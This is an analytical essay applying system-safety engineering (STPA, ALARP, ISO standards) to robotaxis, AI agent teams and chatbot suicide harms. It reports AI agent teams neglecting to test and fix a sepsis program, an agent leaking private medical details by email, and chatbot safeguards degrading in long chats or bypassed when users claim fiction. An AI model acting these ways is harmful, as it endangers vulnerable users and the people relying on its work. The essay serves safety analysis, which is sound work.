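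Koopman's other concern is who bears the remaining risk. Suppose that human drivers on certain roads kill four car occupants and one pedestrian a year, and that robotaxis would kill no occupants and two pedestrians. Total deaths fall from five to two, so the robotaxis pass the test of positive risk balance, but walking becomes twice as dangerous. The pedestrians gain nothing unless they also ride in the cars. ALARP partly covers this, because HSE tells its inspectors to subtract from a measure's benefits any risk it transfers to other people, and to consider the people at greatest risk as well as the total risk.

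Waymo's record so far shows no transfer of risk to pedestrians or cyclists as a whole. Waymo had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists. Waymo gives no separate figures for children or people in wheelchairs, who are a small share of pedestrians and whom a detector might detect less reliably. Doubling the risk to such a small group would barely change the pedestrian total.

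The usual reply to Koopman is that delaying driverless cars also kills people. Kalra and Paddock warn that wrongly doubting a safer car would prolong the risks of human driving, which killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. Waymo cites later RAND modelling, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

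That argument depends heavily on how fast the fleets grow. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, so even perfect cars would have saved only about three lives so far. The large savings come in later decades, if robotaxis replace much of human driving, and a badly handled crash can also delay that. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that public backlash against an immature technology could stop the industry. Cruise is a partial example, because General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 but Waymo kept expanding.

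Koopman's standard and early release conflict less than they seem to, because a company can be held liable for negligent driving without taking its cars off the road. They do conflict when a regulator has to decide whether to halt a service. Waymo's figures imply that its cars prevent about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose they drove five million miles a week, and a regulator halted all of them for four weeks to repair a fault. If the passengers travelled with average human drivers instead, there would be about 62 injury crashes that Waymo's cars would normally have prevented, so the fault would have to be quite dangerous to justify the halt.

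California's order was much narrower, since it left the cars on the surface streets, where the evidence for their safety is strong. No one knows how many extra injuries the order might cause, if any, because Waymo has no reliable freeway crash rate to compare with that of human drivers. With that much uncertainty, someone has to bear the burden of proof, and the DMV placed it on Waymo. The restriction stays until the company shows that its corrections work. Similarly, when the uncertainty about a chemical plant is large, HSE expects the owner to adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight.

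## System safety and accidents without failures

The number of people a robotaxi service injures depends on more than its cars. Uber's poor supervision of its operators contributed to the death in Tempe, and no test of the car's sensors or brakes could have revealed that problem. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, argues more generally in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who operate it and the organisation that manages them, so engineers cannot establish it by checking the parts one at a time. She also argues that safety and reliability are different properties, and that improving one can make the other worse.

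### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. As with SOTIF problems, a part can meet its requirements every time and still cause an accident if the requirements are wrong.

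One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that disappeared during its descent in December 1999. Each of its three legs carried a sensor to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut down the descent engines at once. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the movement made the sensors give false signals. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. Leveson and John Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, suggest a reason: the software was not supposed to be running at that stage, but the programmers started it early to spread the processor's workload. It registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. Even from a standstill, a fall from that height in Martian gravity ends at

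√(2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 17 metres a second,

or nearly 40 miles an hour. The legs, sensors and software had all met their requirements. A ground test should have exposed the problem, but a design error had left the sensors miswired, and the team did not repeat the test with the correct wiring.

This account is probably correct, but not certain. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board found "compelling evidence" of an early shutdown, but without flight data it could not rule out other causes, such as a loss of control. Whatever the cause, the design contained the flaw, which would have destroyed a lander that had survived everything else.

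A part can also be unreliable without putting anyone in danger. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. A wrong forecast may cost an airline money, but crews get updates from real-time measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather. Unreliable forecasts are safe only because these protections are dependable. If an airline began carrying less spare fuel because the forecasts were usually right, the same error could be dangerous.

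Dobbe's opposite example is face recognition. Greater accuracy makes it more useful to someone who wants to single out and marginalise a group of people. Whether that is a safety problem depends on what counts as harm. Guide 51 limits harm to health, property and the environment, while Leveson includes any loss that the people concerned find unacceptable. Dobbe's example is a safety problem only under Leveson's wider definition, but the lander and the forecasts qualify under both.

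Leveson illustrates the conflict between reliability and safety with a pressure tank. A stronger tank ruptures less often, so it is more reliable, but when it does rupture the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse.

### Accidents as a control problem

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as the result of inadequate control. Engineers start from safety constraints, which are limits on what the system may do, such as "the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground". A controller enforces each constraint by acting on a process, and receives feedback about the result. The controller can be a program, a person or an organisation.

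Every controller chooses its actions according to a process model, its picture of the state of the process. A pilot's process model is a set of beliefs, and a program's is a set of stored values. Accidents often happen when the model is wrong. According to John Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024), false feedback from the lander's legs put "on the ground" into the computer's process model, and the computer then disabled the engines in mid-air.

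Controllers form a hierarchy, which Leveson calls the control structure. A regulator sets rules for a ferry company, the company sets schedules for its crews, and the crews operate the ships. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized. The berth did not suit this type of ship, so crews filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. An assistant boatswain normally closed the doors while the first officer stayed to check. That day the first officer went to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as officers often did. Lowering the bow and leaving early each solved a practical problem, but together they left the ship low in the water with nobody checking the doors.

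*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, USENIX, 2024) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The article describes a 2021 outage at Google that began when a program that reduces unused computing quotas received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low. Working as designed, the program scheduled a cut to match. Google delayed such cuts for several weeks so that people could stop a mistaken one, but nobody was notified of this cut, so the engineers who could have acted had no feedback and the delay was useless.

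### Automatic emergency braking in four steps

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. It has four steps, which engineers repeat as the design develops. The following analysis of automatic emergency braking is a simplified example.

**Step 1: define the purpose.** Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, the boundary of the system and its hazards. Here the loss is death or injury. The boundary takes in the car, its driver and the manufacturer, but not the weather or the driver behind. This system has two hazards, or states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions:

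- H1: the car is too close to a person or object to avoid hitting it.
- H2: the car slows so sharply that a following driver cannot avoid it.

A system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time before anyone gets hurt, which gives people a chance to notice and correct it.

**Step 2: draw the control structure.** Analysts usually draw a diagram, but a table can hold the same information.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What its process model must get right |
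|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Sets the braking rules, sends software updates | Crash reports, customer complaints | How often cars brake wrongly or fail to brake |
| Driver | Steers, brakes, accelerates, switches the system off | View of the road, warnings | Whether the system is on and what it can handle |
| Braking computer | Applies and releases the brakes | Camera, radar, wheel speed, pedal positions | Where people are and how fast the car is closing on them |

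In step 3, analysts identify unsafe control actions by checking each control action for the four ways it can be unsafe. For each unsafe action, they record the controller involved, the context in which the action is unsafe, and the hazard it leads to.

| How the action is unsafe | Braking computer | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | Does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not reacting | H1 |
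| Provided when it causes a hazard | Brakes hard on a clear road with another car close behind | H2 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Brakes after the distance to the pedestrian has become too short to stop | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian | H1 |

**Step 4: find the loss scenarios.** Analysts ask how each unsafe action could happen. Falzone and Sloss group the possibilities into four kinds. Each could explain why the car does not stop for the pedestrian, and none requires a broken part. The computer may have good data but a bad rule, such as one that requires too many detections before braking. Its feedback may be wrong because low sun dazzles the camera. Its command may have no effect because the frightened driver has stepped on the accelerator and the designers let the accelerator cancel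 automatic braking. Or the brakes may work as designed but the car slides on ice.

Releasing the brakes too soon is less obvious. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and starts braking at 7 metres a second every second when a pedestrian is 14 metres away. It needs two seconds to stop. After 1.5 seconds it is about a metre from the pedestrian and still moving at

13.9 − 7 × 1.5 = 3.4 metres a second,

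or 12 km/h. At that distance much of the person may be hidden below the camera's view. If the network stops detecting anyone, the process model changes to "road clear" and the computer releases the brakes. Each component has done its job. The analysis therefore yields a new requirement: after losing sight of a person, the computer must keep braking until the car has stopped or another sensor confirms that the path is clear. ISO 26262 can then determine how dependable that function must be.

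The same step applies to the manufacturer. Drivers complain when a car brakes for no reason, but may never notice that it failed to react to a pedestrian who jumped clear. A company that relies on complaints will probably hear far more about H2 than about H1, and may release an update that makes the car slower to brake. The remedy is better feedback, such as recordings of every time a driver had to brake hard for a person the computer had not reacted to.

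### Evidence that STPA works

Google's early trial is the most cited evidence from software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a Google service. Doing the analysis at the start would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for so little work, but the judgement was made after the outages had happened. Later analyses are better evidence because they found problems in advance. Falzone and Sloss say that Google's teams found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. They do not say how many of these scenarios an ordinary design review would also have caught.

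Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods of fault trees, HAZOP and FMECA (the extended form of FMEA) had found, along with many more, and cost much less. In some comparisons, the organisers had withheld a real accident from the analysts, and only STPA found its cause. This is a good test because the analysts could not use hindsight. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves, and their handbook gives no scenario counts or hours worked for readers to check.

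STPA plausibly finds more scenarios involving software, because FMEA starts from the failure of a part and isn't designed to consider parts that work as specified. A 2018 presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, also points out that FMEA covers many failures that don't endanger anyone. These failures still matter for keeping the machine running, so STPA is a poor replacement for FMEA in planning maintenance or estimating how often a valve will stick.

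Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems:

| System | How the AI works | Human role | Sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of sepsis in premature babies, Netherlands | Linear regression, a simple weighted sum | A clinician decides | A meeting with the developers and a published paper |
| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes, Canada | Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward | None in the dosing loop | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
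| Text-to-image programs for storyboards | Large generative models | An artist uses it as a tool | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

They found that all four steps carried over, but that analysts needed extra guidance where a model was opaque, acted on its own or produced complex outputs. They wrote up this guidance as PHASE, a version of STPA for AI. The benefits they list include finding hazards that build up from several minor problems and tracing each harm to someone who can prevent it. The three systems are different enough to show that the method can be used widely. They did not run a rival method on the same systems, so the study does not measure how much STPA adds.

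Practitioners may find the method harder than researchers do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier interview study, led by Rismani, in which people working on AI products struggled to connect controls on components with hazards of the whole system.

Software engineers have begun to apply STPA to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take several steps on their own. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can read a calendar, change events and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why, so the tools in combination leak private medical information even though each one works correctly.

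Doshi and colleagues use an adapted STPA to derive the rule that an agent's emails must not contain details private to someone else. They propose that a separate program enforce the rule by blocking such emails. In a formal model of the agent, an automated search found no remaining way to break the rule with the given tools. They have not yet built the system, which would depend on private information being labeled correctly.

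### Objections to the method

Kroll and colleagues largely share Leveson's view. Their title refers to the area under the curve, a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another. They argue that AI companies treat such scores and alignment as evidence of safety, although both are properties of a component. They recommend STAMP for AI but raise serious doubts about it.

STPA does not produce probabilities. An analysis of the pressure vessel would produce the requirement to close the inlet valve in time, but no figure such as one failure in 2,000 demands. The vessel's owner could not use STPA alone to choose a SIL, or to decide whether another valve is worth the money under ALARP. Leveson argues that probabilities are unknowable for the software and human decisions that cause many modern accidents, so a calculated figure gives false comfort. This is a good reason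 to start looking for hazards without waiting for numbers, but a weaker reason to do without them afterwards, because budgets are limited and somebody has to choose which scenarios to deal with first. Engineers can use STPA to find the scenarios, then estimate rates for those that involve valves and relays.

The results also depend on the analyst. John Thomas wrote in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012) that STPA had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. He later set out a fixed form for loss scenarios in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), partly so that reviewers can spot gaps.

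A fixed form helps less with the control structure, where the analyst must choose what to include. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, says that a typical diagram at Google has 10 to 15 boxes for software that may have millions of lines of code. Choosing the right level of detail proved very hard to teach in a two-day workshop. Most people who attended a later three-day course enjoyed it but did not analyse their own systems afterwards. Google therefore began building a self-study version with short recorded lessons and homework, after which an expert would join the analysis.

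An STPA analysis can take little time. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a training programme on generative AI that took about 50 hours in total, with three people meeting for roughly an hour a week over four months. The team considered the result accurate but not exhaustive. Analysts can therefore easily limit the time they spend if they accept that they will miss things and cannot know how much they have missed.

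The most serious objection is that the analysis can give false assurance. Any control structure leaves something out, and Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed the structure is, the more easily people will mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. If an analyst of Mars Polar Lander had drawn the leg sensors as reporting touchdown, the diagram would have looked complete but omitted the fatal signal. The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a related worry, that extra controls make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to go wrong. Leveson replies that controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model and keep checking them against it, and that the best remedy is to redesign the system to remove both the hazard and the complexity.

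Her reply is a better answer to Perrow than to Kroll and colleagues, because checking a control against an incomplete model will not reveal what the model lacks. The practical defence is to keep comparing the model with what happens in service and to treat every surprise as a sign that the model is incomplete.

### Safe agents in an unsafe team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested Leveson's central claim unusually directly. They varied the organisation while keeping the model fixed, giving the same job to one AI agent and to a team of nine. They repeated this with five versions of Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, which supported the research.

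In the main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had records from 400 patients, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

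The two goals are incompatible. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient,

while the budget pays for treating only 14 people. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. In the team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times.

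With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means they missed about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model label the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4. The labelling model knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had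 to support each one with a quotation.

Changing the team gives stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled what changed. These are the average gains over the ordinary team across all five models:

| Change | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 13 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 |
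| One coder named as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety specification and safety lead together | 32 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |

Only the combination worked reliably for every model. Having agents review each other's modules did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

STAMP explains part of this result. In the ordinary team, nobody had the job of checking the complete program and correcting it. The safety lead had a goal, responsibility for checking the whole program and permission to change any file. But when the researchers told every coder to take responsibility for the whole system and fix any problem, the gap remained, even though each coder then had much the same goal and powers as the safety lead. Assigning the problem to one particular agent seems to have made the difference. Kroll and colleagues draw a similar lesson from human organisations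 with good safety records, which spread safety duties widely but make clear who is accountable for decisions.

Two other tasks gave weaker support. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, teams scored 12 to 17 points lower on safety than a single agent for four of the models, but only 3 points lower for Mythos Preview. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well there. When agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims, Opus 4.1 teams clearly scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their score above the single agent's. Most of the other models showed smaller gaps.

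The experiments use the single agent's choice as the standard of safe behaviour. A team that spent less and missed more patients was still following one of its two instructions, so part of the gap reflects a different choice between conflicting goals. All the models came from one company. Even so, identical agents produced very different results depending on how the researchers organised them, as Leveson would expect. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one programming task and the smallest on the other, so to know how a team will behave, a developer has to test it on the job it will do.

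## How safety engineers read chatbot harm

A developer can test a sepsis program on the job it will do because somebody has defined that job. Nobody has defined ChatGPT's job that way. People use it for homework, code and tax questions, and some tell it that they want to die. Families and US states have sued its maker, OpenAI, over the conversations that followed.

In the terms of IEC 61508, a general chatbot fits the role of "equipment under control", the machine that contains the hazard. It is not a safety-related system, because it does not bring dangerous equipment to a safe state. The safeguards around it perform the safety functions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes one such safeguard, in which classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check the chatbot's answers and block those that go against its safety training. This comparison is useful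 only if a conversation can cause harm in the engineering sense.

### Alleged harms and the definition of harm

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. The states also allege poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data.

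Death and bodily injury are harm under any safety standard, but psychological injury is less obvious. The 1999 edition of Guide 51 included "physical injury or damage to the health of people" in its definition of harm, and the 2014 edition dropped the word "physical". A psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital damages their health, so it counts under either wording. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a borderline case, so an engineer would need a threshold for it, such as a clinical diagnosis. Bad tax advice and data collection fall outside Guide 51 but inside Leveson's wider definition.

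The wider definition makes it harder to agree on what counts as harm. Rismani and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crashing, but people dispute which effects of AI are harmful. The hazard analysis later in this section uses suicide as its example because nobody disputes that it is a harm.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims of safety, so they could win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Seven private suits go further, with claims that include wrongful death and assisted suicide, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs say OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning far too ready to agree with users and flatter them.

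OpenAI replied to the states that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and all the states' allegations may date from before then, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

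Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, faced similar claims earlier. Megan Garcia sued it in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its characters' words were protected speech. It barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no trial tested whether the chatbot had caused the deaths. Kentucky sued the company the same month, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presents the case as a model for other states.

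### Foreseeable misuse

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid users to ask for help in harming themselves or to get around the safeguards, and it blamed the harm partly on misuse and unforeseeable use.

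Under Guide 51's rule on foreseeable misuse, the terms of use matter little. A distressed teenager who ignores them is about as predictable as a driver who stops watching the road. Presenting a dangerous request as research for a novel is also misuse, but anyone who has tested a chatbot would expect people to try it. Dobbe therefore objects to calling the results of foreseeable malfunctions "unintended harms". A court may apply a different test of foreseeability, so OpenAI could still win with an argument that a safety engineer would reject.

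Talking to ChatGPT about distress may be an intended use rather than misuse. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that people were turning to ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support. Two months later, it wrote that ChatGPT could provide "a supportive space" for them. If support is an intended use, the designers have to plan for people whose condition gets worse during the conversation.

### Medical software must have a stated purpose

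Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, a company that sells software to treat depression must first write down the product's intended use and foreseeable misuse. It then identifies hazards, estimates and reduces the risks, and weighs the residual risk against the medical benefit. It keeps collecting information after the product goes on sale. Analysts can use a statement of intended use, such as "for adults with mild depression who are seeing a clinician", to judge who could be harmed, how badly, and who might notice in time.

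In the United States, a chatbot's purpose also determines whether medical device law applies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) briefing *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) explains that software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The maker's statements, the product's design or the way the maker distributes it can show this intent. If two companies sold chatbots built on the same model and only one promised to treat depression, only that company might need the FDA's permission. The FDA has not reviewed most mental health apps, because their makers sell them as wellness products.

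The FDA asked a committee of outside experts about therapy chatbots in November 2025. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair opened by saying that the meeting would not focus on general AI tools. Pamela Scott of the FDA then applied ISO 14971 to therapy chatbots and listed failure to identify a crisis as a potential hazard.

The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, and several ways of widening its use:

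| Use | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescription for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access to care, but trials should measure how often it misses signs of danger |
| Sale without prescription to people with a diagnosis | Much riskier, and conceivable only for mild depression |
| Diagnosing and treating depression with no clinician | Riskier again, because current AI cannot reliably detect suicidality |
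| Diagnosing and treating several conditions with no clinician | The highest risk |
| Use without prescription or clinician by people aged 21 or under | Strong discomfort |

A general chatbot doesn't claim to diagnose or treat anyone, so device law may not apply to it. But people with any condition can use it without a prescription or a clinician, and OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13. People can therefore use it in much the way the committee considered most dangerous.

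Some purpose-built chatbots are more closely controlled. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee about Therabot, a therapy chatbot that improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. Earlier versions, which his team trained on support forums and therapy transcripts, had given unsafe or ineffective answers, so experts wrote new training material by hand. During the trial, staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. The trial is therefore good evidence for Therabot under staff supervision, but much weaker evidence for a chatbot that people use alone.

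Others at the meeting disagreed about where to draw the line. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot, argued that such products can remain low risk under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research group NCHR, replied in effect that wellness and treatment overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her point is persuasive for any product that holds open-ended conversations, since labeling it a wellness product does not prevent a user's problem from becoming a crisis.

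None of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026 was a generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app developer. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general, which proposes assessing them by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Under that exclusion, a general chatbot that isn't legally a device could rate high on both measures and still not be reviewed.

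### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies this to the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time:

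800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week.

Another 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the groups overlap.

These figures measure exposure, which is only one component of risk. Any large population includes people with suicidal thoughts, so the count isn't evidence that ChatGPT caused those thoughts. But rare failures matter when so many people are exposed. If one in 1,000 of these people received a seriously harmful answer, there would be 1,200 such cases a week.

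OpenAI cautions that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably. Suppose a classifier detects 95 percent of users who show these signs and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1.14 million people a week and wrongly flag about 8 million, so only one flag in eight would be right. The company could reasonably show all nine million people a crisis line's number, but it could hardly call the police to their homes.

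OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated evaluation found that the model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. A safeguard that failed 9 percent of the times it was needed in real use would barely reach SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. But OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. Many of the failures may also be clumsy answers rather than dangerous ones.

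It is also uncertain what counts as a failure. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Suppose every response is truly either acceptable or not, and each clinician independently judges it correctly with probability p. Two clinicians then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

and agreement of 74 percent gives p ≈ 0.85. A single clinician would misjudge about 15 percent of responses, which is more than the 9 percent the model got wrong. A panel would do better, but only if the disagreements are mistakes. If good clinicians simply favour different approaches, there is no correct label to find.

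### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work better in short exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly recommends a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

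Length would matter even without this weakening. If a safeguard holds for 99.9 percent of messages and its failures are independent, it fails at least once in

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1 percent

of conversations with ten risky messages, but in 39 percent of those with 500. Real failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a developer who tests only short chats will still be too optimistic.

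OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that can carry over to a new chat for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. This figure is hard to interpret without a starting rate. It could mean that safe responses rose from 60 to 90 percent, or from 30 to 45 percent, which would leave more than half of responses unsafe.

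### A hazard analysis of a chatbot and a suicidal user

OpenAI says it defines types of harm, measures them, checks the definitions with experts, changes the model or product, and measures again. This is a sensible way to improve responses. An STPA analysis would also include the parents, staff and regulators who are supposed to help keep users safe. Rismani and colleagues did not apply STPA to a chatbot. The analysis below is an illustration based on safeguards OpenAI has described, and OpenAI did not produce it.

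**Step 1: define the purpose.** The first loss is that a user dies or is injured through self-harm (L1). The second is that someone loses privacy or useful help for no good reason (L2). The system includes the chatbot, the company, parents and the regulator. What happens in the rest of the user's life is outside it. Three hazards can lead to these losses:

- H1: a suicidal user is in a conversation that encourages self-harm or makes it easier.
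- H2: a suicidal user relies on the chatbot and has no working route to a person who can help.
- H3: the service treats a user who is not in danger as if they were.

Hazards H1 and H2 can lead to loss L1, and hazard H3 can lead to loss L2. The controlled process is the conversation, because engineers cannot keep a person in a safe state the way a valve keeps pressure within limits.

**Step 2: draw the control structure.**

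| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What its process model must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets rules, investigates, orders changes | Company reports, complaints, lawsuits | How often conversations go dangerously wrong |
| Company | Trains the model, sets thresholds, approves releases | Test scores, samples of real chats | How well the safeguards work in real use |
| Parent | Sets limits on a teenager's account | Alerts, and what the teenager says | Whether the teenager is in danger |
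| Crisis routing | Moves a sensitive chat to another model | Signs of acute distress | Which chats need more careful handling |
| Classifier | Blocks an answer | The text of the answer and the chat | How dangerous the answer is |
| Chatbot model | Answers, declines, directs the user to human help | The user's messages, notes from earlier chats | Whether the user is in danger now |

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began routing some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer. OpenAI says these models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

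**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** The control action here is the chatbot model directing the user to human help, for example by giving a crisis line's number and encouraging them to call.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The user hints at a plan, and the model answers as if the question were ordinary | H1, H2 |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The model gives the number and ends the chat, although the user has just said the line did not answer | H2 |
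| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model gives the number only after it has supplied dangerous information | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The model gives the number once, then returns to ordinary conversation while the user is still in danger | H1, H2 |

**Step 4: find the loss scenarios.** The last row matches the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI described. Each scenario below could explain this weakness, and each leads to a requirement.

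| Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The model follows a bad rule, under which giving the number once is enough | After explicit signs of suicidal intent, the service stays cautious until it meets criteria that clinicians have set |
| The user says the questions are for a novel, and the model starts treating the chat as fiction | A later claim of fiction does not cancel earlier signs of danger |
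| The user opens a new chat, and the model has no record of the old one | Safety information carries over between chats for a limited time |
| The model gives the number, but the line does not operate in the user's country | The service offers help that exists where the user is, and an alternative if it fails |
| The company tests short chats and overestimates the safeguards | Before release, the company tests conversations as long as the longest that real users have |

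OpenAI's safety summaries address the third scenario, but they also create a new hazard because they can be inaccurate. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary wrongly recorded a novelist's plot as a personal plan, it could lead to H3 in every chat until the summary expired.

The classifier is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but it may read the same misleading text. If both fail because a user falsely claims to be writing fiction, that is a common cause failure. A stricter classifier could block the most dangerous details whatever reason the user gave. It would also sometimes block legitimate answers to nurses and novelists, so the company would have to decide which details are dangerous enough to justify this.

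Parents are a useful second protection because they have information that the software lacks. But an alert reaches them only if the teenager uses a linked account, and it could make matters worse if a parent is causing the distress. The requirement would therefore include another trusted adult. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring a trusted emergency contact for teenagers, with parental oversight.

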